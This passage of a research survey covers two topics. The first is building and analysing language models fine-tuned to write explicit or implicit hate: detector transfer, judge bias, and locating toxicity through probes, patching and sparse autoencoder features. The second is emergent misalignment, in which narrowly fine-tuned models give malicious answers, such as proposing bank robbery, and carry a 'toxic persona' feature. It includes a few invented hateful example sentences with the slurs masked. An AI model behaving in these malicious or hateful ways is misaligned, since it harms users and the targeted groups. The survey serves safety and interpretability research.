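Some of the poor transfer may be because BERT is small and old. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned newer embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The largest, NV-Embed, has seven billion weights. Trained on IHC, it reached a macro-F1 of 81.2 on IHC, 77.0 on SBIC, 72.6 on DynaHate and 84.8 on ToxiGen. The best earlier score on ToxiGen for a model trained on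 IHC was 64.5.

The ToxiGen score is surprisingly high. It exceeds the model's score on the corpus it was trained on, and is less than two points below the 86.7 that NV-Embed gets after training on ToxiGen. So a detector can learn from human tweets to recognise machine-written stereotypes. The score may be high because ToxiGen's tidy sentences are easier to judge than tweets full of references to current events, or because the models had already seen the test data. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of these datasets in the models' training details, which makes prior exposure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

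Cheremetiev and colleagues also fine-tuned three generative models with seven or eight billion weights on IHC, and these scored only 60.1 to 64.5 on SBIC, so size doesn't fully explain NV-Embed's higher score. Its training to represent whole texts probably helped.

In another version, NV-Embed stayed frozen and only a small classifier on top learned from IHC. It scored 72.7 on SBIC and 76.6 on ToxiGen. This result is relevant to the control missing from the prototype experiments. If a model with no specific training on hate separates implicit hate this well, the separation in the HateXplain-trained BERT may be less a result of HateXplain than it seems. BERT is much smaller than NV-Embed, though, so this is only weak evidence.

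None of the corpora in this study is slur-heavy, so the results can't show whether training on explicit hate transfers as well. This gap is common. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that earlier work on transfer used only a few implicit corpora, such as ToxiGen, IHC, DynaHate and SBIC. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) still calls reliable transfer between datasets difficult.

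A better design would divide each corpus into explicit and implicit posts, train on one part and test on the other. This would keep the source of the posts much more constant than comparing HateXplain with SBIC does. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses this design with four datasets, three of which have labels for explicitness. It sorts posts in the fourth, DynaHate, by whether they contain overt slurs and epithets, so an openly hostile post without a slur would count as implicit.

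### Extremist in-group language

Coded hate is harder for a detector because the post doesn't contain the knowledge needed to understand it. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and from Incels, a misogynistic forum, and tested how well language models understand the forums' slang. Not all of these terms are hateful, since members also use them to show they belong.

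The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified in-group terms with an F1 of 80.0 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. Incels users build many new words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which makes the words easy to spot. Without those words, the F1 for Incels fell to 71.0.

Identifying a word as code is different from defining it. When the model was given only an Incels term and a general description of the task, experts judged 44.7% of its definitions correct. With fuller instructions and ten example posts, the share rose to 90.3%. For Stormfront terms, the share with ten posts was only 73.5%. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols. Example posts can't reveal that KLASP stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle" unless one of them spells it out.

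Their other experiment is closer to how a model organism is trained. They continued training XLM-T, a model for social media text, by hiding words in about nine million posts from each forum and having the model predict them. They then fine-tuned it to label hate. Training on Stormfront raised macro-F1 on hate against immigrants from 77.0 to 78.1, and training on Incels raised it on hate against women from 78.8 to 79.9. But Incels posts lowered the score for immigrants by 0.9 points, and Stormfront posts left the score for women unchanged.

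These differences are small enough to be noise. If they are real, learning to predict words in hateful text taught the model something about particular targets that helped it with a labelling task. That would fit the idea that an organism trained on explicit hate learns more than a general habit of abuse, although both forums also contain plenty of implicit and coded hate.

### Choosing a judge

Measuring how often an organism writes hate requires a judge, and the choice of judge can easily determine the result. Suppose two organisms each write hate in 40% of their outputs, one explicitly, with slurs, and the other implicitly, without them. Suppose also that the judge catches 90% of the explicit hate and 30% of the implicit hate, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless text. It will flag 37% of the explicit-hate organism's outputs and 13% of the implicit-hate organism's. A researcher who trusted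 those figures would conclude that explicit data made the model almost three times as hateful, even though both organisms write hate at the same rate.

If $r$ is the true rate of hate, $t$ the share of hateful outputs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, the flagged rate is $rt + (1-r)f$. So

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{flagged}} - f}{t - f}.$$

A researcher can estimate $t$ and $f$ by having people label a sample of outputs without knowing which organism wrote them. Each organism needs its own estimates. The correction is unreliable when the judge misses most of the hate, because a small error in $t$ then changes the result a lot. In the example, the correction gives the right answer of 40% for the implicit-hate organism if $t$ is estimated at 0.3, but 62% if it is estimated at 0.2.

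Proskurina and colleagues tested BLOOMZ-Guardrail, a three-billion-parameter safety classifier, and it did worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate. It scored 68.5 on OLID and 59.3 on HateXplain, but 49.5 on IHC and 44.2 on SBIC. Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, was less consistent, with its best score on HateXplain and its worst on OLID. Hartvigsen and colleagues give examples of statements that fool Perspective API and other classifiers. Some are polite stereotypes that the classifiers rate as harmless, and others are harmless sentences that they flag for mentioning a minority. The test of the detoxifying method DExperts on implicit hate also relied on Perspective.

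Asking a language model for a verdict isn't automatically better. *Cracking the Code* (2025) asked three chat models from 2023 whether tweets from IHC were implicit hate or neutral. One model, with seven billion weights, had an F1 of 0.10. A simple classifier trained on that model's activations for the same kind of tweets reached 0.63, although, as with the prototypes, only the classifier had labelled examples. Newer models may do much better, but this result is a good reason to check a prompted judge against human labels before relying on it.

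Some judges would detect one organism's hate more reliably than the other's for other reasons. Hartvigsen and colleagues used a version of HateBERT as the classifier when generating the adversarial part of ToxiGen, so an organism trained on those statements could learn to write text that HateBERT in particular misses. A judge trained on ToxiGen, by contrast, would recognise the hate of a ToxiGen organism more reliably than that of a /pol/ organism. The judge should therefore have no connection with either training corpus.

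The target group also affects a classifier's score. Cheremetiev and colleagues tested their NV-Embed classifier on a sentence calling different groups stupid. It gave a probability of hate of 0.53 when the sentence was about white people, 0.69 when it was about Jews, and 0.41 when "they" replaced the group. At a cutoff of 0.6, an organism could appear more hateful than another just because its corpus was about different people.

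Prototypes built from 50 examples per class worked almost as well as those built from 500, so a researcher could instead label 50 hateful and 50 harmless outputs from each organism and use them to build a separate judge for each. Nobody seems to have tried this on generated hate, and the researcher would still need a fresh labelled sample to measure how many hateful outputs each judge misses. Human raters may not know the terms used in coded hate either. But a researcher who trained the organism has its corpus, and can show raters or a language model ten posts that use an unfamiliar term before asking what it means.

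## Where hate is represented inside the model

Counting hateful outputs, even with a good judge, can't show which part of an organism's network produces them. Studies of toxicity inside language models try to find this out, but they may be looking for any of three things:

- Recognition of abusive words: some activations change when the text contains a slur or a swear word.
- Recognition of hostile meaning: some activations change when the text is hostile to a group, whatever words it uses.
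- Production of hateful text: some part of the network makes hateful next words more likely.

Four invented sentences about the same group separate the two kinds of recognition:

| Sentence | Slur | Hostile to the group |
|---|---|---|
| "Another [SLUR] family on our street. Throw them out." | Yes | Yes |
| "He called my brother a [SLUR] on the bus." | Yes | No |
| "Such warm people. I just wouldn't leave one alone with the till." | No | Yes |
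| "Such warm people. They brought soup when I was ill." | No | No |

A probe trained and tested only on slur-filled abuse and harmless text could have learned to detect either slurs or hostile meaning. Testing it on a hostile and a non-hostile sentence, each written with and without a slur, can show which it learned. A probe that detects the word gives high scores to both sentences with a slur, while one that detects the meaning gives high scores to both hostile sentences.

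Recognising hate is separate from producing it. An instruct model may recognise hostility in a post very well but decline to write anything similar, and a model that has memorised a slogan may repeat it without recognising hostility in general. Recording activations while the model writes doesn't fully isolate production, because every word the model writes becomes part of its input. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, trains probes on activations averaged over the model's generated words, excluding the prompt. Once the model has written a slur, its later activations also reflect reading one. Activations from just before a hateful word isolate production better.

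### Detection and generation

A text generator processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's activations at a time. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out some rescaling, this is

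$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}, \qquad z_k = w_k \cdot x^{L},$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ and $m^{\ell}$ are what attention and the MLP add, $x^{L}$ is the final total, and $w_k$ is the row of the output matrix for token $k$.

In *Redefining Experts* (2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue that earlier work confused components that detect toxicity with components that generate it. Silencing neurons because they respond to toxic text may damage the model's understanding of language and leave the source of the toxic output in place.

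To find where models detect toxicity, researchers tested how well single neurons and whole layers separated toxic from harmless comments. On Jigsaw, the average AUC was 0.55 for neurons and 0.63 for layers, so neither separated the comments well. In models that generate text, the best layers were about 60% to 80% of the way through the network.

For generation they used a different procedure, called EigenShift:

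1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a classifier marks the toxic tokens.
2. The researchers collect the final activations just before toxic tokens, and do the same for harmless text.
3. They split the output matrix into a set of directions by singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and find the directions along which the two sets of activations differ most.
4. They shrink the entries of $\Sigma$ for those directions, so that the directions have less influence on the next word.

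In LLaMA-2, this reduced the share of toxic outputs from 11.1% to 4.7% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.2 to 9.8. In GPT-2 XL, the share of toxic outputs fell only slightly, from 8.8% to 8.0%.

The distinction between detection and generation is useful, but the experiment is weak evidence that they happen in different places. Shaik and colleagues looked for generation components only in the output matrix, so they couldn't have found them anywhere else. The output matrix also comes after all the layers, so editing it can't change the activations for a given text, and a probe that detects hate from those activations would work exactly as before. Because the procedure starts from single tokens that a classifier marks as toxic, it is probably better at finding the source of slurs than of polite stereotypes.

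### Toxic neurons and preference training

An earlier account placed toxicity in a small number of MLP neurons. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons,

$$m^{\ell} = \sum_i c_i^{\ell}\, v_i^{\ell},$$

where $c_i^{\ell}$ is how active neuron $i$ is on the current token and $v_i^{\ell}$ is its value vector, a fixed list of numbers that it adds to the residual stream in proportion. Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely.

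In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on Jigsaw comments using the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, then looked for the value vectors most similar to it. Some of the closest matches promoted swear words, some sexual words, and others insults like "idiots" and "coward". One promoted "losers", "filthy" and "apes", which could help dehumanise a group. Subtracting a single value vector from the last layer's activations lowered the average Perspective score of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the most likely next word changed from an expletive to "work".

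This is good evidence about how models produce abusive words, but the same search would be hard to use for implicit hate. The ToxiGen statement about poverty and education uses only ordinary words. A neuron that made "poor" more likely after a group's name would contribute to the stereotype, but its list of promoted tokens would not look toxic.

The 94% accuracy of Lee and colleagues' probe may be less impressive than it sounds. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports 94.3% for a similar probe, trained on 15,294 toxic and 144,277 harmless Jigsaw comments. Labeling every comment in that data harmless would be about 90% accurate. The same study also distinguishes more carefully between recognizing toxicity and producing it. It treats the 100 value vectors closest to the probe only as potential sources of toxicity, and counts a neuron as an actual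 source if it also activates on prompts that lead to toxic continuations.

Lee and colleagues then used DPO to train GPT-2 to prefer harmless continuations over toxic ones. The toxic value vectors barely changed, but their neurons became less active. They concluded that the model had learned to bypass its toxic capabilities without losing them. Reactivating those neurons restored the toxic behaviour.

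Later work found that dampening toxic neurons explains only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured the reduction as movement along a toxicity probe's direction and attributed 4.9% of it to dampened toxic neurons. In an expanded version co-authored with Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), they used activation patching on four base models. Setting 256 toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium to their average post-DPO activations lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO training lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore accounted for 24% of the effect in that model, and for as little as 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The 4.9% and 24% figures measure different things, but by either measure most of the effect comes from other neurons.

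Yang and colleagues found the rest spread across the MLPs. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Patching all the neurons that contributed less lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports a similar spread in toxicity probes, whose weights are distributed over many dimensions. The directions the probes find also differ between layers, with cosine similarities usually below 0.5.

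A researcher who searches a hate organism for a few "hate neurons" may find the ones for swearing and miss most of what training changed. This is an inference from experiments that removed toxicity from ordinary models, and adding hate by fine-tuning may work differently.

### A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on abusive tweets

The study closest to an explicit-hate organism is a blog post, *Executing Toxicity Mechanistic Localization of Toxic Behavior in a Fine-Tuned Transformer*. Its author fine-tuned a GPT-2-style base model on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected, and compared the result with the starting model in five steps:

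1. Activation drift. The author measured how far the two models' residual streams differed at each layer. The difference was small in the early layers and large in the late ones.
2. Logit attribution. Because the residual stream is a sum, each layer's contribution to the score of token $k$ is $w_k \cdot (a^{\ell} + m^{\ell})$. The rise in the scores of toxic tokens came from the middle and late layers.
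3. Activation patching. The author replaced the toxic model's activations with the base model's. In early and middle layers this had little effect, but in roughly layers 8 to 11, presumably the last four of twelve, toxicity collapsed.
4. Component patching. In the late layers, replacing the output of the MLPs reduced toxicity much more than replacing the output of attention.
5. Reverse patching. The author put the toxic model's activations into the base model. This did almost nothing in early layers, raised toxicity modestly in middle layers, and raised it sharply in late ones.

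The author concludes that toxic fine-tuning acts late in the network, mostly through the MLPs, which produce the toxic words.

Some of these results would have appeared no matter which layers held the important changes. Each layer adds to the output of the previous layers, so drift can build up even if every layer changed by the same amount. Patching the whole residual stream at the end of the last layer gives the toxic model the base model's final activations, so its predictions must nearly match the base model's. For the same reason, reverse patching at that point must make the base model behave like the toxic one.

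The toxic model apparently stayed toxic when it received the base model's activations at its middle layers, which suggests that the weight changes responsible for its toxicity were in later layers.

Even this finding depends on how the author measured toxicity, which was largely by the probability of toxic tokens. This measure favours late layers because they have the final influence on every next word, hateful or harmless. Repeating the analysis for a harmless word that the tweets also made more likely, such as "lol", would be a simple check. If that word also depended on the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, the finding would be about learning new words in general.

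The author also argues that toxicity is not a low-level lexical change, but a measure based on the probability of particular words can't show that. According to the post, the base model already swore, and fine-tuning mainly made abuse directed at groups more likely. This may be more interesting than the layer numbers, because it would mean the model learned whom to abuse as well as how. But only a small minority of the tweets carry Davidson and colleagues' hate-speech label, and no copy of the model was trained on harmless tweets, so it is unclear how much of the change came from Twitter's style.

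*Executing Toxicity* has not been peer reviewed and was its author's first project in this field. The author warns that it may contain errors and plans to repeat the work on a slightly larger model. It is a useful example of the method but not strong enough evidence to settle where explicit hate is produced.

### Signals in the early layers

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, emphasise early layers instead. They studied five models with one to three billion weights, none of which they had trained on hate. For each layer, they averaged the activations over 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts and added up the absolute differences:

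$$S^{\ell} = \sum_i \left| \mu^{\ell}_{\text{toxic},i} - \mu^{\ell}_{\text{neutral},i} \right|.$$

In Qwen2.5, the strongest signals were in the MLPs of layers 1 to 5, although the MLPs of the last layers also scored highly. In Phi-2 and Gemma, both attention and MLPs had strong signals in the early layers. In the later layers, the signal was mostly in the MLPs for Phi-2 and in attention for Gemma.

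With a second method, Beniwal and Singh measured how strongly the model's certainty about its next word depended on each layer, and compared toxic with neutral text. The layers that stood out were among the first seven in TinyLlama but late in Llama-3.2-3B (layers 19 to 23). Since the method was the same for both, the difference probably comes from the models. The abstract's statement that toxicity is disproportionately in early MLPs is therefore too general, and Beniwal and Singh acknowledge in the paper that location varies between architectures.

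The early signals may also simply reflect rude words. One of the two prompt sets, ParaDetox, pairs toxic sentences with neutral rewrites that keep the meaning. An invented example is "The [EXPLETIVE] bus is late again" and "The bus is late again". They differ only in a rude word, and the activations will differ as soon as the model processes it, even though neither sentence is about a group. The score $S^{\ell}$ also makes no adjustment for scale, so a layer with larger activations tends to get a higher score.

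*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) supports this explanation, tracing the confidence of a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B largely to a few features in the earliest layers. One responds to slurs about mental capacity, and another to expletives and slurs against particular groups. These features continued to predict the probe's output throughout the network. A probe in a late layer can therefore succeed because early layers detected a word and later layers passed that information on.

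### Why activation differences and patching disagree

A large difference in activations needn't have much effect on what the model writes. If $\Delta h$ is the difference between two sets of activations, and $g$ is how sensitive the score of a hateful next word is to each activation, then patching changes that score by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx g \cdot \Delta h.$$

Here is an invented example with one early and one late feature:

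| Feature | Difference between toxic and neutral text | Sensitivity of the hateful word's score | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, responds to slurs | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Late, prepares an attack on the group | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |

The early feature's activation difference is 20 times as large as the late feature's, but the late feature has 20 times the effect when patched, so a study of activation differences and a patching study would rank the two in opposite orders. Beniwal and Singh's second method measures something like the sensitivity alone, and it does so for the model's certainty about the next word rather than for hateful words.

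*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models, points out that a probe may rely on information the model does not use.

Patching one component at a time can also miss redundant components. If two MLPs carry the same information and either is enough, replacing one changes nothing, and a researcher will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Beniwal and Singh ran different prompts through one model to find where it responds to toxic text. *Executing Toxicity* compared two models on the same prompts, which shows what fine-tuning changed. GPT-2 probably recognised most common slurs before it saw any of the tweets, so fine-tuning would have required little change to the layers that recognise them. Both studies could therefore be right if early layers recognise abusive words and late layers learn to produce them.

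Beniwal and Singh tested their locations by editing the weights there. Editing the selected MLPs lowered the share of outputs that the safety classifier PolyGuard flagged by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing attention raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively. Early MLPs therefore seem to have some influence on TinyLlama's output, but without edits to other layers for comparison, these figures don't show that the early layers matter most.

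### How the choice of text decides what researchers find

To look for toxicity inside a model, researchers first have to choose examples of it, and most choose explicit ones. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, looked for toxic features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B by running a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each SAE. They kept the features that responded most strongly or to the most tokens, then read automatically written descriptions of them and discarded the irrelevant ones. This left three to eight features per layer.

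They then set these features to zero while the models continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Average toxicity fell by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Steering against a single feature had a larger effect. In Gemma, steering worked almost as well at layer 10 as at layer 20, without making the text less fluent. In GPT-2, it worked better at layer 5 than at layer 10, but at high strengths almost all the output was incoherent. Incoherent text can score low on toxicity without being an improvement.

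The Gemma result qualifies *Executing Toxicity*, because layer 10 is less than halfway through the network. The last layers may produce the abusive word, but changing a middle layer can still prevent it.

Goyal and colleagues' list of terms contains no claims about anybody, so a feature for "this group steals" would probably not have responded to it. Their main measure of success, the output's Detoxify score, has a similar bias because, according to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), that classifier was trained mostly on explicit data. The score would still have improved if steering had removed only the swearing and left every stereotype in place.

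*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) selects its examples differently but has the same problem. The method deletes each token of a generated text in turn and keeps the activations only for tokens whose removal lowers a classifier's toxicity score by enough. In the sentence about the till, the hostility comes from several ordinary words together. If the classifier rates the whole sentence as harmless, the method keeps nothing from it.

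Probes trained on Jigsaw comments produce much the same result. Yang and colleagues trained a toxicity probe for each of their four models, and most of the tokens closest to the resulting directions were swear words. Researchers who start from abusive words and find a representation of abusive words haven't shown whether implicit hate shares it.

### The failed search for a ToxiGen direction

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for toxicity directions using implicit text from ToxiGen and found none that worked. They describe the attempt in an appendix to *From Directions to Cones*, a paper mainly about truth. For truth, they found sets of directions in instruct models that could switch the answer to a simple factual question between "Yes" and "No".

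First they calculated a direction $r$ as a difference in means, the average activations for ToxiGen's toxic statements minus those for its benign ones. They removed it from the model's activations by ablation,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The model stopped refusing outright, with answers such as "I cannot respond", but it still wouldn't generate toxic text. They also tried the difference in activations between a model that generates toxic output and one that doesn't. Ablating that direction made the output unintelligible.

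One possible explanation is that implicit hate has no single direction. ToxiGen covers 13 groups and many stereotypes, so the average might keep only what they share, such as a disapproving tone. This would be an important difference from explicit hate, but there are at least three other explanations.

Refusal training is the most obvious confound. Yu and colleagues list only instruct models. A toxic statement about a minority may activate whatever triggers a refusal in these models, so the difference in means could be partly a refusal direction. The loss of outright refusals after ablation fits this well. The model could have had other ways of avoiding toxic text that the ablation left intact.

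The experiment may also have tested whether the model recognises toxic text rather than whether it produces it. The averages come from statements that the model read, so $r$ should mostly reflect recognition. There is no reason to expect a model that can no longer recognise toxic text to start writing it. Adding $r$ while the model writes, preferably in a base model, would be a more natural test of production.

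Finally, the method may have been unsuitable. The same appendix reports that it also failed to find a set of directions for sentiment in film reviews, although earlier work had found a linear representation of sentiment. If the method can't find something as simple as whether a review is positive, its failure on ToxiGen is only weak evidence about implicit hate.

Noise in ToxiGen's labels is a less likely culprit. Suppose that $p$ of the statements labelled toxic and $q$ of those labelled benign are really toxic, and that the errors are random. If $\delta$ is the true difference in means, the researcher gets

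$$r = (p - q)\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.1$, roughly the figures from Hartvigsen and colleagues' larger check, $r$ is half as long as $\delta$ but points in the same direction. Ablation uses only the direction, so random labelling errors would have little effect in a large sample. Systematic errors, such as those mainly affecting statements about certain groups, could still change the direction.

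Jigsaw directions had more success. Yang and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction from the activations of the base version of Gemma-2-2B, and the model's toxicity score fell from 0.488 to 0.260. But the two experiments differ in more than the text. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity in base models, while Yu and colleagues looked for toxic output from instruct models after ablation.

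Other evidence suggests that models do represent the difference between ToxiGen's toxic and benign statements. Probes trained on ToxiGen work on the small base model Olmo-1B, and Cheremetiev and colleagues' classifier, built on a frozen embedding model, also detected ToxiGen's toxic statements quite well. Proskurina and colleagues found signs of implicit hate in activations even where a trained output layer missed it. These results make it more likely that implicit hate has a usable representation, but they don't show whether changing that representation would change what a model writes.

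One experiment could distinguish between most of the explanations. A researcher would compute a Jigsaw direction and a ToxiGen direction by the same method in both the base and instruct versions of one model, then add each direction during generation. If the ToxiGen direction worked only in the base version, refusal training would be the likely cause of the failure. If it failed in both versions while the Jigsaw direction worked, that would point to something about implicit hate or about ToxiGen itself. If neither direction worked in either version, the method would be at fault.

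### Questions for each organism

An explicit-hate organism is better for studying how a model comes to produce abusive words, because slurs are definite tokens whose scores researchers can trace back through the layers, as in *Executing Toxicity*. Researchers studying how a model represents hostile meaning are better served by an implicit-hate organism, because its training text has few abusive words that a probe could detect instead of the meaning.

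| Question | More suitable organism | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers make slurs more likely? | Explicit | Logit attribution and patching, repeated for a harmless word that also became more likely |
| Does a slur change how the model treats the rest of the sentence? | Explicit | Patching at the slur, scored by the hostility of what follows |
| Where does the model link a group to a trait? | Implicit, trained on stereotypes | Patching at the group's name, scored by the probability of a whole hostile ending |
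| Does the model connect a code word with the group it refers to? | One trained on forum text | Similarity between the activations for the code word and the group's name, before and after training |
| Do slurs and stereotypes share a representation? | Both | A direction from each, tested on the other organism |

Single-token scores don't suit the implicit-hate organism, because no single word expresses the hostility. A better score for patching would be $\Delta$, introduced earlier, which compares the probability of a hostile ending after the target group's name with its probability after another group's. If replacing the activations at the group's name in layer 12 lowered $\Delta$ from 0.69 to 0.1, most of the link that training created would depend on what the model had computed about the group by that layer.

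The middle layers are a reasonable place to start looking. Yu and colleagues changed their models' answers about facts most reliably at 60% to 75% of the depth, and a stereotype is a kind of factual claim, though usually false or misleading. Shaik and colleagues' best detection layers were at similar depths. But nobody seems to have traced implicit hate through a generator trained to write it, so it is only a guess that explicit hate changes the last layers and implicit hate the middle ones.

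Without the harmless-text controls described earlier, a researcher may locate the style of Twitter or GPT-3 instead of hate. The two organisms may also share changes that have little to do with words or groups, such as changes in the persona features linked to emergent misalignment. A direction that works in both organisms could therefore represent either hostility to a group or a generally unpleasant character. Testing it on rude text with no target group would help distinguish the two.

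## Effects on prompts that have nothing to do with hate

Prompts unrelated to hate can show whether fine-tuning changed more than how a hate organism writes about certain groups. If a user asks how to make money quickly and the model suggests robbing a bank, it has learned something broader than hate. An ordinary suggestion such as freelance work means the training probably changed little beyond how it writes about those groups. Neutral prompts are also useful to someone who doesn't know what a model was trained on, because its activations on ordinary text may reveal the topic.

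### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. It came to light in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked about other subjects, the model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

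Two controls help to explain the result. *Emergent Misalignment*, the team's own post about the experiment, reports that a copy trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. The "educational" copy, trained on examples in which the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, also showed none in the main tests. The flaws in the code therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for the effect, and the apparent intention behind them matters too.

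In the later version in Nature, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) distinguish emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved on other prompts. A model fine-tuned on hate that writes a racist joke on request may therefore have lost only its refusals. To test for emergent misalignment, researchers need questions that don't ask for anything harmful.

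### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each domain and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. After fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer, GPT-4o gave malicious or illegal suggestions on unrelated prompts. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the version trained on bad car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

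The same training had about the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This result fits poorly with Giordani's view that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training, although that version had still learned to be a helpful assistant.

To find out what had changed inside the models, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder:

1. They trained it on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features.
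2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the documents that activated these ten features most.

The strongest feature, which the team called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that use role-play. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

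The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had ranked the features by their rise in nine of those misaligned models. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad data provide better evidence. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

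Obviously and subtly wrong advice differ in somewhat the same way as explicit and implicit hate. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on subtle errors recommended fewer illegal acts than those trained on obvious errors, but were slightly more misaligned overall. The scoring may explain part of this, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent and replaced. By analogy, an organism trained on implicit hate could be as misaligned as one trained on explicit hate and differ mainly in which features are active. The analogy is limited because bad advice isn't hate, and GPT-4o wrote both kinds of advice in the same chat format.

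A rise in the toxic persona feature would be hard to interpret in an explicit-hate organism, because the feature responds to toxic speech anyway. The evidence would be more convincing if the feature rose on neutral prompts and subtracting it removed harmful answers to those prompts.

A few steps of training on harmless human-written datasets made GPT-4o mildly incoherent and misaligned, and harmless fine-tuning can also raise toxicity in small models. A forum organism therefore needs a control trained on harmless forum posts here too.

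### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) argues that narrow fine-tuning uses a persona the model already has. The evidence comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answer through this model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains and kept the four main directions of difference for each domain. Each set of four directions spans a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

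If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the perpendicular, unit-length directions of two such subspaces, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{4}\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions, divided by four. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones. Between domains, the persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513. The model apparently uses much the same activations for a reckless programmer as for a reckless sports adviser.

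Nadaf also made subspaces for writing style from contrasts such as formal and casual language. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace. In this model, then, a reckless character is mostly distinct from writing style, though the two overlap far more than they would by chance.

Nadaf then tested whether the persona subspace causes misalignment:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
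|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed in the same way | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, at increasing strengths | 0.0% to 45.4% |

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, during text generation, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems to matter more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it.

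The removal result has a serious weakness because the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour in its training data, whose score fell from 0.902 to zero. Removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, and so hardly able to learn to behave like one. A hate organism trained this way might be harmless on neutral prompts only because it never learned to write hate.

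The educational control also failed in Nadaf's own fine-tunes. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version gave them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The gradients at the first training step differed in the expected direction, but only slightly. A gradient from harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers more strongly than the gradient from insecure code did.

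### Distance from the training data

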